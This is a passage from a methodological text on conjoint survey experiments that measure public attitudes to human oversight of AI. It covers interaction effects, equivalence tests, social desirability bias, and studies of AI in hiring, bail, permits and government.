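Comparing the effect of stakes with and without approval gives the same answer. Raising the stakes from discomfort to death lowers acceptability by 0.34 for an unchecked system and by only 0.04 for an approved one, again a difference of 0.30. So "approval matters more when the stakes are high" and "the stakes matter less when there is approval" describe the same result.

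Like an AMCE, an interaction depends on the reference level. If the researcher compares approval with sample review instead of with no check, the effect is 0.02 for discomfort and 0.20 for death, and the interaction falls to 0.18. Egami and Imai also point out that, in the conventional calculation, every combination that includes a reference level has an interaction of exactly zero. With no check and discomfort as the references, a results table would show an interaction of zero for an unchecked system that could kill someone, even though people like that combination least.

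Egami and Imai propose comparing each combination's result with what the averages predict. Unchecked systems average 0.13 below the overall mean of 0.50, and systems that could kill average 0.10 below it, so an unchecked system that could kill should win 0.27 of the time. It wins 0.20 of the time, 0.07 less than predicted. An approved system that could kill wins 0.08 more than predicted. The difference between these two departures, 0.15, is the average marginal interaction effect. The choice of reference level doesn't affect comparisons between such departures, but the mix of profiles does, because it changes the averages.

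This measure helps find unusual combinations in a survey with many attributes. To test only whether oversight matters more when stakes rise, it is clearer to report the effect of approval at each level of stakes, with its confidence interval, and to name the two levels of oversight compared.

### Floors and ceilings

Some interactions appear only because a percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100. Suppose respondents say whether they would accept each system. When an error causes discomfort, 80 per cent accept an unchecked system and 92 per cent accept an approved one. When an error causes death, 40 per cent accept the unchecked system and 67 per cent accept the approved one. Approval adds 12 percentage points in the first case and 27 in the second, so it seems to matter more when lives are at risk. But it could not have added more than 20 points in the first case, because 80 per cent already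 accepted the unchecked system.

A logit model uses odds, the share who accept divided by the share who refuse. Approval raises the odds from 4 to about 12 when the stakes are low and from 0.67 to about 2 when they are high. The odds triple in both cases, so there is no interaction in a logit model.

The choice of scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit an ambulance service that wants to know how many more people would accept its system, while odds suit a researcher who models each answer as a hidden strength of preference plus some noise. If the two scales give different results, the researcher should report both and avoid strong claims about the interaction. A reversal, in which approval raises acceptance at one level of stakes and lowers it at another, will appear on either scale.

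In a forced choice, giving both profiles in a pair the same stakes can reduce floor effects. The average profile then wins half the time at every level of stakes, so no level starts nearer the floor. Shared stakes are also more realistic. If the computer draws the stakes separately for each profile, some pairs compare a system for fatal emergencies with one for minor calls, a choice no ambulance service faces. Shared stakes do require a different analysis. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns against treating a feature of the context as if the computer had drawn it independently like any other attribute.

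### Showing that an interaction is too small to matter

Suppose the survey of 1,000 people estimates the interaction at 0.03 instead of 0.30. With the standard error of 0.024 calculated earlier, the p-value is 0.21 and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.017 to 0.077. This result would not show that people want approval equally whatever the stakes, because the data are also compatible with an interaction of 0.07.

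Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was not statistically significant. The kiosk study in *Balancing automation and discretion* found no significant effects, but with only 43 people it could easily have missed a large interaction.

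In an equivalence test, the researcher tries to reject the hypothesis that the interaction is large enough to matter, instead of the usual hypothesis that there is no interaction.

1. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets a bound Δ, the smallest interaction that would matter. In the ambulance survey, setting Δ = 0.05 ignores any difference worth less than one extra error per 100 cases.
2. The survey gives an estimate d and its standard error s. Suppose d = 0.01 and s = 0.024.
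3. The researcher tests whether the true interaction could be −0.05 or lower. The test statistic is (d + Δ)/s = 0.06/0.024 = 2.5.
4. The researcher tests whether it could be 0.05 or higher. The statistic is (d − Δ)/s = −0.04/0.024 = −1.67.
5. Each test is one-sided at the 5 per cent level, so the first statistic must be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645. Both pass, and the researcher can conclude that the interaction lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

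A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the bounds. Here it runs from −0.0295 to 0.0495, so it is just inside them. The confidence level is 90 per cent because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5 per cent in one tail.

If the estimate is 0.03, the second statistic is only −0.83 and the test fails. The interaction is then neither significantly different from zero nor demonstrably small, so the researcher has to report that the result is inconclusive.

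An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, gives the example of two groups whose average mood differs by 0.32 points, where the researcher considers any difference under 0.5 unimportant. With 15 people in each group, the result is inconclusive, but with 200 in each group and the same averages, the gap is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than 0.5.

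Equivalence tests need large samples. Even if the true interaction were exactly zero, the survey of 1,000 people would pass the test only a little more than a third of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 1,900 people.

The conclusion also depends on the bound. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a bound can use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This bound is easy to calculate, but it lets researchers with small samples dismiss large effects as negligible. A bound tied to something people care about, such as one extra error per 100 cases, is easier to defend.

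### Job seekers judging AI hiring systems

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) used an equivalence test to compare two explanations of why people want safeguards. If applicants value the right to appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common, whereas if they value it as a sign of respect, the error rate need not matter. Older research on fairness gives some support to the second explanation, since people judge a decision fairer when they have had a say, even if it came too late to change anything.

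The researchers recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific. Each compared eight pairs of hiring systems, choosing which they would prefer to be evaluated by and rating how acceptable each system was. Unlike most samples of the general public, this one consisted of people who might soon be evaluated by such systems.

The systems varied on six attributes:

- **Decision authority:** the AI decides alone, the AI screens applicants before a human decides among those who pass, or the AI makes suggestions and a human decides.
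- **Error rate:** the system wrongly rejects about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.
- **Explanation:** applicants get a meaningful explanation or none.
- **Opt-out:** applicants can or cannot ask for a human evaluation from the start.
- **Appeal:** a human will or will not look again at a rejection.
- **Bias audit:** an independent audit is or is not available.

The researchers posted their hypotheses and analysis plan before examining the data. The plan set a bound of 0.05 on the change in each safeguard's effect as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent.

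Compared with an AI that decided alone, a system's chance of being chosen was 0.287 higher when a human decided after AI suggestions and 0.257 higher when a human decided after AI screening. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 0.285. These effects are similar partly because the error rate fell by 20 percentage points, each of which raised the chance by only about 0.014. The next table gives each safeguard's average effect and how much it changed as errors became more common. Its first row combines the two levels in which a human decides.

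| Safeguard | Average effect | Change from 10% to 30% errors | 90% confidence interval of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 |

The intervals for appeal, opt-out, explanation and audit all lie within the 0.05 bound, and those for appeal and opt-out also lie within 0.03. Job seekers therefore valued these safeguards about as much when the system rarely erred as when it often did.

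The advantage of a human decision over an AI deciding alone fell at the highest error rate, whereas error correction predicts a rise. It was 0.285 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. The drop is significant in the linear regression but not in a logit model (p = 0.21).

A floor effect probably explains the disagreement, since win rates that are already low have less room to fall. Working back from the published averages, an AI that decided alone won about 45 per cent of the time at a 10 per cent error rate and about 20 per cent at a 30 per cent error rate. Systems with a human decision won about 74 and 44 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap in percentage points narrowed, but a human decision multiplied the odds of winning by about 3.4 at the lower error rate and 3.1 at the higher one. Wang and colleagues sensibly decline to conclude that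 people care less about human decisions when an AI makes more errors.

Scale also mattered for appeals. They seemed to add 0.025 more when a human was already making the decision, but this interaction was not significant in the logit model either.

### Why an appeal might keep its value

A rough calculation shows that the simplest version of error correction fits the results badly. At 0.014 per percentage point, an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection would be worth about 0.14 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 0.43 at 30 per cent. In the survey, an appeal was worth 0.150 at 10 per cent and hardly any more at 30. Even if applicants expected appeals to reverse only a quarter of wrongful rejections, the value should have risen by about 0.07 between those two rates, which is well outside the confidence interval.

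Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Respondents preferred, by 0.030, a human who decided after AI suggestions to one who decided after AI screening. This preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common, though it should have, because only the first human can see the applications that the AI would reject.

The results are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, which would mean that an employer cannot make up for removing the right to appeal by buying more accurate software. But Wang and colleagues leave other explanations open. Applicants may trust appeals less when a system makes more errors, which could offset their greater need for them. They may also have taken the right to appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate, which would violate information equivalence. The profiles did not state how well appeals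 worked or how long they took. Dignity, a wish to be heard and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate them.

The table format may also have led respondents to judge each row by itself, a risk Brauner cautioned about. Someone who counts the attractive rows will give an appeal the same weight whatever the error rate, even if they want appeals only to correct mistakes. Most respondents noticed the error rate, since 92 per cent correctly identified it as a feature that varied, but they may not have considered it together with the appeal row. Researchers could test this by describing the same systems in short stories, or by asking people directly how many wrongful rejections they expect an appeal to reverse.

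Wang and colleagues also tried to measure how widely people shared the preference for human decisions. About 77 per cent of respondents chose systems with a human decision more often than systems without one. But eight choices are too few to measure any one person's preference well, and a simulation in which everyone had the same preference produced almost as much variation between respondents as the real data.

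### Varying the stakes

The hiring experiment varied how often the system was wrong but kept how serious each mistake was roughly the same, because a wrongly rejected applicant always lost a chance at a job. It therefore cannot show whether people want more human involvement when mistakes are more serious.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) varied stakes directly in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, but they asked about explanations rather than supervision. Across 20 real AI applications, they found that people cared more about explanations when stakes were high. Because these applications also differed in other ways, they then wrote high-stakes and low-stakes versions of five of them, such as allocating vaccines and making hiring decisions, and varied whether the resource was scarce. Among 84 people who saw every version, high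 stakes raised the importance of explanations by about a third of a standard deviation. This effect did not detectably depend on scarcity.

A further experiment with 261 people varied the AI system's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent. Explanations mattered slightly less for more accurate systems, as expected if people want them in order to correct errors. But even at 90 per cent accuracy, people rated explanations as clearly more than moderately important. Wang and colleagues found a similar result four years later with a different method and a stricter test.

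The results changed when people had to choose between explanations and accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues showed 112 people a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable AI with no accuracy. People leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high. So high stakes made people want explanations more, but also made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. The slider's design favours accuracy somewhat, since an AI with no accuracy is useless, but that doesn't explain why the stakes made a difference.

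The effect of stakes on this trade-off was also smaller among 1,344 people who each saw one combination of stakes and scarcity (0.06 standard deviations) than among people who saw all four (0.12). Conjoint experiments show respondents many levels of stakes in a few minutes, so they may exaggerate how much stakes matter to someone who hears about a single system in the news.

Later research found that high stakes can also make people choose a human over a more accurate algorithm. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) told 143 German students that an algorithm would carry out a service successfully 70 per cent of the time and a human expert 60 per cent. Success paid €4, so choosing the human cost 40 cents on average. When the service was driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, 50.7 per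 cent chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8 per cent when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather.

The two findings are compatible because Nussberger's participants traded accuracy against explanations from an AI, while the German students had to give up a human to get greater accuracy. The German finding is weaker evidence about stakes, though, because each student judged one of six quite different services, so the stakes changed along with the task. Students also rated the gravity of choosing recipes at nearly 8 out of 10. Filiz and colleagues describe conflicting earlier work, including a study in which Renier and colleagues varied the consequences of an algorithm's error and found no effect on people's aversion to algorithms.

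In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) kept the task constant and changed only the label describing its stakes. They asked 600 people to act as managers and assign projects labelled low, medium or high stakes to a human worker or an AI. Each project came with the expected accuracy of both and a score for how much the human would enjoy the work. One point of accuracy counted as much as 2.96 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. Participants never chose a form of oversight, and the labels may mean different things to different people, but the result fits the earlier finding that people give accuracy more weight when stakes are high.

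Experiments on permits, health care and bail, and military studies that cross lethality with automation, come closer to testing oversight itself. In any of them, "people care more about oversight when the stakes are high" can mean that oversight has a larger effect on acceptance, or that people would tolerate more errors to get it. An invented ambulance example shows how the two can differ. Suppose human approval has a weight in a logit model of 0.5 when an error causes discomfort and 1.0 when it causes death, while each extra error per 100 has a weight of −0.1 and −0.4 respectively. Approval matters twice as much when a patient could die, but people would accept only 2.5 extra errors per 100 for it (1.0/0.4), compared with 5 when the worst outcome is discomfort (0.5/0.1). Measuring both requires varying oversight, stakes and error rate in the same survey.

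## Checking for socially desirable answers

All the estimates so far depend on respondents answering sincerely. But someone who doesn't much care whether a supervisor checks an ambulance service's AI may still choose the supervised system because it looks like the responsible answer. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research and governance, lists this problem, called social desirability bias, among the known limits of surveys.

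### Where the bias could enter

Respondents might endorse human control of AI because it sounds responsible, which would inflate the effect of approval in the invented ambulance survey. They might also hide how little they mind harm to strangers, which would inflate the effect of stakes.

Some kinds of pretence would leave the estimates untouched, though. Suppose that a respondent's reported rating of a profile with oversight level a is the true rating plus a push, s(a), towards the answer that others approve of. Then

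observed AMCE = true AMCE + s(approval) − s(no check).

If people rate every system half a point lower to seem cautious about AI, the bias cancels out when systems are compared. If they instead add 0.1 to supervised systems and take 0.2 off unchecked ones, the survey overstates the effect of approval by 0.3. People may also feel the most pressure to ask for a supervisor when a patient could die, and then part of the interaction between oversight and stakes would reflect that pressure rather than their real views. Even a uniform bias can distort the share of people who accept a given system, because that share is not a difference between two ratings.

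*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and distinguishes three motives for misreporting. People may fear a concrete penalty, want others to think well of them, or want to think well of themselves. Fear of a penalty can distort answers; among Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax, 85 per cent denied it. But respondents face no penalty for an opinion about dispatch software, and an online survey has no interviewer to impress. Self-image is therefore the most likely motive in a survey about AI, and several of the usual remedies do not address it.

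### What a table can hide

Researchers often choose conjoint experiments for sensitive subjects, hoping for more honest answers. Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2018), in a working paper later published as *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?* (2021), gave two reasons why this might work. Respondents weighing several features may not notice that one of them is sensitive, and those who do notice can justify an awkward choice by some other feature. For example, a person who prefers an unchecked forecasting system to a supervised one that picks ambulances can tell themselves that forecasting is safer.

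A conjoint table with few attributes does little to hide a respondent's view of a sensitive one, such as oversight. With three attributes of three levels each, the chance that two randomly drawn profiles differ only in oversight is 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27, or about 7 per cent. Over eight pairs, 46 per cent of respondents will see at least one such pair, where they cannot justify their choice by any other feature. Adding an error rate and a cost, again with three levels each, cuts the 46 per cent to about 6 per cent.

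Respondents may look straight at the sensitive row even in a long table. Horiuchi and colleagues cite eye-tracking work by Jenke and colleagues in the article's *Supplementary Materials*, suggesting that people reading tables are good at finding the few rows that matter to them. A written vignette may hide a sensitive attribute better.

Most of the earlier evidence came from comparing vignettes with direct questions. For example, when Auspurg and colleagues asked people directly whether gender should affect earnings, 89 per cent of the better educated and 78 per cent of the less educated said it should not. The difference between the two groups disappeared when people judged vignettes. Horiuchi and colleagues object that two formats can produce different answers for reasons unrelated to honesty.

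### Separating honesty from attention

One experiment compares two conjoint tables, one that hides the sensitive attribute and one that exposes it. Exposing an attribute makes people pay more attention to it, which enlarges its effect even if everyone answers honestly. So the researchers measured the extra attention separately, using a feature nobody has a reason to lie about.

1. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk about the environment and about their tendency to manage the impression they make. They mixed these questions with others about shoes to disguise the purpose.
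2. About a week later, 3,075 of these people each saw 20 pairs of athletic shoes, described by ten attributes, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy each shoe. The sensitive attribute was whether the maker used eco-friendly materials.
3. One group saw ordinary conjoint pairs, except that the two shoes always differed in their materials. Another group saw pairs that were identical in everything but the materials, so nothing else could hide or excuse a choice.
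4. Two more groups saw the same two kinds of pairs with gel cushioning as the attribute that always differed.
5. Horiuchi and colleagues then calculated how much each attribute's effect grew when it was the only difference. For cushioning, the growth measures attention alone. For eco-friendly materials, it measures attention plus any pressure to look green.

The main analysis covered 1,444 people who seemed likely to change their answers to look good. It excluded people who scored low on impression management, and people who had openly said they cared little about the environment and so had nothing to hide.

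| Attribute | Effect when only this attribute differs | Effect when the others vary too | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-friendly materials | 1.86 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 3.0 |
| Gel cushioning | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 3.0 |

The effect of eco-friendly materials grew by 0.39 points more than the effect of cushioning, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.66. That is about two thirds of 0.62, the AMCE in the ordinary conjoint table, and the published article summarises both of its studies with this fraction. The ordinary table therefore removed an amount of bias equal to about two thirds of the AMCE, but the experiment can't show what share of the total bias this was, because it can't measure how much remained.

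The result depends on how attention works. If showing an attribute alone adds a fixed amount to its effect, the effect of the materials grew by 0.39 more than attention can explain. If it multiplies the effect by a fixed factor, both effects tripled and there is no sign of bias. Horiuchi and colleagues had registered the comparison of ratios as their main test, and it found no significant difference. They consider the two tests equally justifiable, which is reasonable, but it leaves the study with one test that indicates bias and one that doesn't.

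They also ran the analysis on everybody else and found extra growth of only 0.13, with an interval of −0.13 to 0.39. The gap between the two groups is 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.19, so the data don't establish that the groups differ, even though the bias seems to appear just where it would be expected.

The second study asked about candidates for Congress, with a sexual harassment scandal as the sensitive attribute. It had no comparison attribute like gel cushioning. Instead, a random half of the respondents read that the researchers might invite them to a face-to-face interview, which should make people more anxious to look good. If varying every attribute helps people answer honestly, this warning should increase the penalty for a scandal mainly when the candidates differ only in the scandal. Among all respondents, the warning barely changed the penalty, which went from 2.63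 to 2.69 points on a seven-point scale when only the scandal differed, and from 2.17 to 2.21 when everything varied. Varying everything reduced the bias by an estimated 0.03 points, with an interval of plus or minus 0.31.

That was the analysis they had registered. The larger estimate comes from the tenth of respondents whom an algorithm picked out as most sensitive to the warning. The algorithm predicted each person's reaction without using that person's own answers, which guards against selecting people because of chance variation in their answers. Still, the estimate changed considerably with the algorithm and its settings, and it shrank as the selected group grew. Horiuchi and colleagues call their results exploratory and ask for confirmation.

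### When respondents notice but answer the same

A much larger set of experiments found evidence to the contrary. Dahl (2018), in *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, randomly assigned 7,059 respondents in two studies to designs that made a sensitive feature more or less noticeable and left more or less room to justify an inappropriate answer. The designs significantly changed what respondents thought the research was about but had no detectable effect on which candidates they preferred. Another version of the abstract reports the same pattern but describes six designs instead of three. Dahl concludes that researchers should not adopt an otherwise inferior design out of fear of this bias.

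Nobody can check a preference between imaginary candidates against a record, so respondents may have had nothing to hide, or they may have hidden their true preferences equally well in every design. Both readings support Dahl's practical advice, but only the first suggests that the answers were accurate. The result also fits the full sample in the congressional study, where the table's ability to hide the scandal made no measurable difference. If conjoint tables reduce the bias, they probably do so for a minority of respondents.

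Another way to hide an attribute is to keep it constant for each respondent. In *Hiding Sensitive Topics by Design?*, Walzenbach (2019) analysed how 1,201 residents of Konstanz, Germany, judged the fairness of childcare fees for five imaginary families. Some saw families of different religions, and others saw only one religion. On an eleven-point scale, respondents who saw a mixture rated the fees of Muslim families 0.07 points lower (closer to "unfairly low") than those of families with no religion. Between respondents who each saw only one religion, the gap was 0.39 points. The difference between the designs fell just short of significance (p = 0.078), and interpreting it as a sign of socially desirable answers assumes that the more discriminatory answer is the honest one.

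The only earlier comparison of this kind, by Auspurg and colleagues, found the reverse. A preference for paying women less appeared only among respondents who saw both sexes, though the difference between the designs was not significant. Holding an attribute constant also makes the estimate of its effect less precise. In the ambulance survey, people who never see an unsupervised system might also care less about supervision because nothing draws their attention to it. A smaller effect of approval would then look like greater honesty.

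### Other tools

Letting people answer in private costs little, and most surveys about AI are already self-administered. In a Norwegian experiment after the 2019 local elections, 4.2 per cent of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 per cent of those who answered on the web. Hardly anyone in either group (0.3 per cent) denied a vote they had cast, so some people misreport to look better even when they answer in private. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that repeated promises of anonymity may backfire by signalling that the question is sensitive.

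In a list experiment, half the respondents get three harmless statements and the other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "An AI should be allowed to send ambulances with nobody checking". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, which keeps individual answers private. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. On average, lists produce more admissions than direct questions. But in the Ugandan tax study, which checked answers against records, the false positive rate was about 18 per cent with a list and 5 per cent with a direct question, apparently because the task confused people. A study of voter turnout also found the list less accurate.

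Lists are also a poor way to measure an attribute's effect. Suppose 1,000 people are split evenly between a statement about a supervised system and one about an unchecked system, and between lists with and without that statement. If half of people agree with each statement, independently of the others, a count of three has a variance of 0.75 and a count of four has a variance of 1. The effect of supervision then has a standard error of

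√(2 × (0.75/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.12,

so an effect of 0.25 would be only about two standard errors from zero. In the conjoint survey the standard error was 0.012.

**Randomised response.** Each person privately flips a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" if it lands tails. The researcher can work out the overall share without knowing whether the coin prompted any particular "yes". A meta-analysis found that the method raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average, but accuracy varied widely in studies that could check answers against records. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, fewer than 23 per cent of respondents trusted the method to keep them anonymous, although more than 79 per cent said they fully understood it. Like the list experiment, it hides answers only from the researcher, so it does not correct for answers people give to protect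 their self-image.

**Asking what others think.** Bursztyn and co-authors asked some people how many others would *say* they agree with a policy, and asked a second group how many would *truly* agree. The two groups' answers differed little, and the researchers concluded that social desirability bias was small in those settings. The same two questions could follow the ambulance profiles. Half the respondents would guess how many people in 100 would say they want a supervisor, and the other half would guess how many really do. The method measures what respondents suspect about other people, and whole populations can be wrong about what their neighbours think.

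Questionnaires can measure the general tendency to give approved answers, usually by asking people whether they have ever done common but slightly shameful things. Researchers then check whether an effect is concentrated among high scorers, or exclude some respondents, as Horiuchi and colleagues and a German validation study of hiring did. But the scores may reflect real differences. Someone who truly never litters may also truly want a person to supervise the AI, and excluding such people would remove sincere preferences along with false ones.

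Paying respondents for accurate answers narrows partisan gaps on factual questions, but it has no use here because an opinion about acceptability has no correct answer. Bursztyn and colleagues find mixed evidence for forgiving introductions such as "people differ in how much they worry about this".

### The test applied to the ambulance survey

In the ambulance survey, the sensitive attribute would be human oversight, reduced to two levels: approval before use and no check. The control should be something people want but have no reason to lie about, such as whether callers can follow the ambulance on a phone map, and it should have roughly the same effect as oversight in the ordinary table. If the two effects start out equal, comparing differences and comparing ratios will show the same one growing more, which avoids the ambiguity in the shoe study. Researchers could adjust how useful the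 map feature is in a pilot until the two effects match.

One group would see ordinary pairs in which oversight always differs, and another would see pairs in which only oversight differs. Two more groups would see the same two designs with the map in place of oversight. Everyone would rate each system from 1 to 7. Results like the invented ones below would suggest bias.

| Attribute | Effect when only this attribute differs | Effect when the others vary too | Difference |
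|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Map for callers | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The extra 0.4 for oversight would suggest that some people support the supervisor more when the question is plainly about supervision. If both effects had grown by 0.7, the researcher would have no evidence that the full table reduces bias, although both designs could still have the same bias.

Even the extra 0.4 could come from sincere answers. A person who sees only the supervisor change may think harder about what supervisors do and decide that they matter, as nobody would with a map. The researcher should therefore also check whether the extra growth is larger among people who score high for managing impressions, by testing the difference between the groups directly.

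This needs its own survey. In the shoe study, the main analysis included 1,444 people with 20 pairs each, and its estimate had a standard error of about 0.14. If a similar share of 1,000 ambulance respondents qualified, the analysis would include about 470 people. Even with 20 pairs each, the standard error would be about 0.25, and a gap of 0.4 could easily be missed. Matching the shoe study's precision would take about 3,000 respondents.

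Testing for indifference to strangers requires a different attribute, because every level of stakes in the ambulance table refers to the same unnamed patient. The researcher could vary whether the patient lives in the respondent's own town or in a distant region. The socially approved answer is that location makes no difference, so here the bias would shrink the effect. It would be evidence of this bias if the effect of location grew less than the control's when location is the only thing that differs.

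### Evidence from questions about AI

No published study appears to have run this test on human oversight, stakes or distance from harm. Economists have compared direct and indirect ways of measuring preferences about self-driving cars. They found an aversion to AI only with the direct method, where respondents gave a lot of weight to social preferences as well as their own. If the same happens with ambulances, asking people directly whether they accept AI would make the public look more hostile to it than they are.

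The other evidence concerns people's own use of AI. Ling and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students how much they and their peers used AI. They found a significant gap between the two, which they examine as a sign of social desirability bias. Students may also overestimate how much their classmates use AI, which would produce a gap even if they reported their own use honestly. Students who do hide their AI use may fear being accused of cheating, a worry that doesn't apply to people judging an imaginary ambulance service.

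## Results for civilian uses of AI

Horvath and colleagues found that human oversight mattered very little in a British conjoint experiment on permits. People cared far more about a system's accuracy and cost than about how much of the decision a person made. If people asked for human control of AI mainly because it sounds responsible, surveys should find a large effect of oversight. Later experiments on medicine and hiring did find much larger effects of human involvement. The results differ partly because the studies defined human involvement differently, and partly because only some of them included an AI that was worse than a person.

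### Permits

Horvath and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Each person saw five pairs of systems for deciding work visas and five for deciding residents' parking permits, and chose one system from each pair. A random half read that the council had little discretion over parking permits because it issued them by location, while the rest read that it had a lot because it issued them according to need and caring responsibilities.

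In every profile, an administrator processed the application, and an algorithm made 100, 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the decision. The AMCEs in the table have standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision: none to 25% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Human share: none to 50% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
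| Human share: none to 75% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Correct decisions: 80% to 99% | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Cost per application: £10 to £100 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Appeal possible: yes to no | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Information about the algorithm: available to unavailable | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

For visas, respondents valued a decision that was 75 per cent human about as much as four extra correct decisions in 100. They valued it about as much as information about the algorithm and less than half as much as a right of appeal.

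Horvath and colleagues conclude that people wanted to limit human input where officials had a lot of discretion. They base this on a 25 per cent human share doing best in that task, but the evidence is thin. Larger human shares did no worse than a fully automated decision, so the results do not show that discretion made people prefer full automation. The fall from 0.04 to 0.01 is also small relative to its margin of error, and it appeared in only one of the three tasks.

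The researchers had also expected human involvement to make up for a system's faults, such as low accuracy or no way to appeal. Five of the 66 interactions they estimated were significant at the 10 per cent level, fewer than the six or seven that chance alone would produce.

The experiment's wording probably reduced the effect of human involvement. An administrator handled the application even when the algorithm made the whole decision, so every system respondents saw included a person. The example screen also gives accuracy as "99% of decisions are correct". The row's label refers to the algorithm, but respondents who thought the figure covered the final decisions had no reason to expect a person to catch errors.

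The average also combines groups that answered differently. People who preferred to deal with officials in person or by phone chose 47 per cent of the fully automated visa systems and 54 per cent of the systems with a 75 per cent human share. People who preferred to use an app showed no such pattern.

### Bail and loans

The permit study gave no accuracy figures for the officials. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) gave the same performance figures for people and algorithms. About 9,000 Americans each compared ten pairs of decision-makers, who decided either which defendants to hold in jail before trial or which applicants should get a bank loan. For bail, each profile gave the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the percentages of white and of minority defendants whom the decision-maker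 wrongly held.

In comparisons between a human and an algorithm, respondents chose the human 54 per cent of the time for bail and 52 per cent for loans, although the figures for both were drawn from the same ranges. These small average preferences can combine opposite ones. In the bail task, about a third of respondents believed that real algorithms are both fairer than judges and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. About 40 per cent believed that judges are better on both counts, and they chose the human 63 per cent of the time. Respondents seem to have relied on their beliefs about real judges and algorithms as well as on the figures they were shown.

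Better performance could outweigh the preference for a human. Bansak and Paulson estimate that most people would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if the crime rate under the algorithm were 8 percentage points lower. The true figure is probably about half that. Each extra point of crime lowers a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by about 1.1 percentage points. An algorithm chosen 46 per cent of the time needs another 3.8 points to match the human, which takes a crime rate three or four points lower. Dividing the full gap between how often each is chosen by the effect of crime gives roughly the published figure, but this overlooks that each choice the algorithm gains is one the human loses.

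The study also asked people directly about their priorities for bail. Racial fairness was the top priority for 26 per cent and avoiding wrongful detention for 20 per cent, but fairness had the least influence on their choices. Removing a 20-point gap between the races in wrongful detention influenced choices only as much as cutting both groups' rates by three points. Bansak and Paulson suggest social desirability bias as one explanation. Another is that respondents had to work out the gap for themselves, but people who took longer over the survey, or who had a degree, gave the gap no more weight.

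In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) found that support for algorithms designed to reduce differences in outcomes between groups fell sharply as the algorithms became less accurate than the alternative.

### The feeling of losing control

People can like a system's results and still dislike being governed by it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,201 people in the United Kingdom three descriptions of government work, one each on tax, welfare and bail. Each description came in one of five versions:

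- **Human:** officials do the job as they do now.
- **AI with benefits:** AI takes over routine work and improves the service.
- **Dependency:** the same as AI with benefits, plus a warning that government could lose the skills to manage without the AI.
- **Contestability:** the same, plus a warning that people may be unable to challenge the AI's decisions fully.
- **Assessability:** the same, plus a warning that the AI's reasoning is opaque.

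Compared with the human version, AI with benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted the state to use more AI fell from 45 to 23 per cent. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the AI described had largely met the demand for it, though some respondents may instead have felt uneasy.

The warnings had a larger effect. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 in the human version to about 5.4 with any of the three warnings, and trust fell below its level in the human version. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read a warning wanted less AI.

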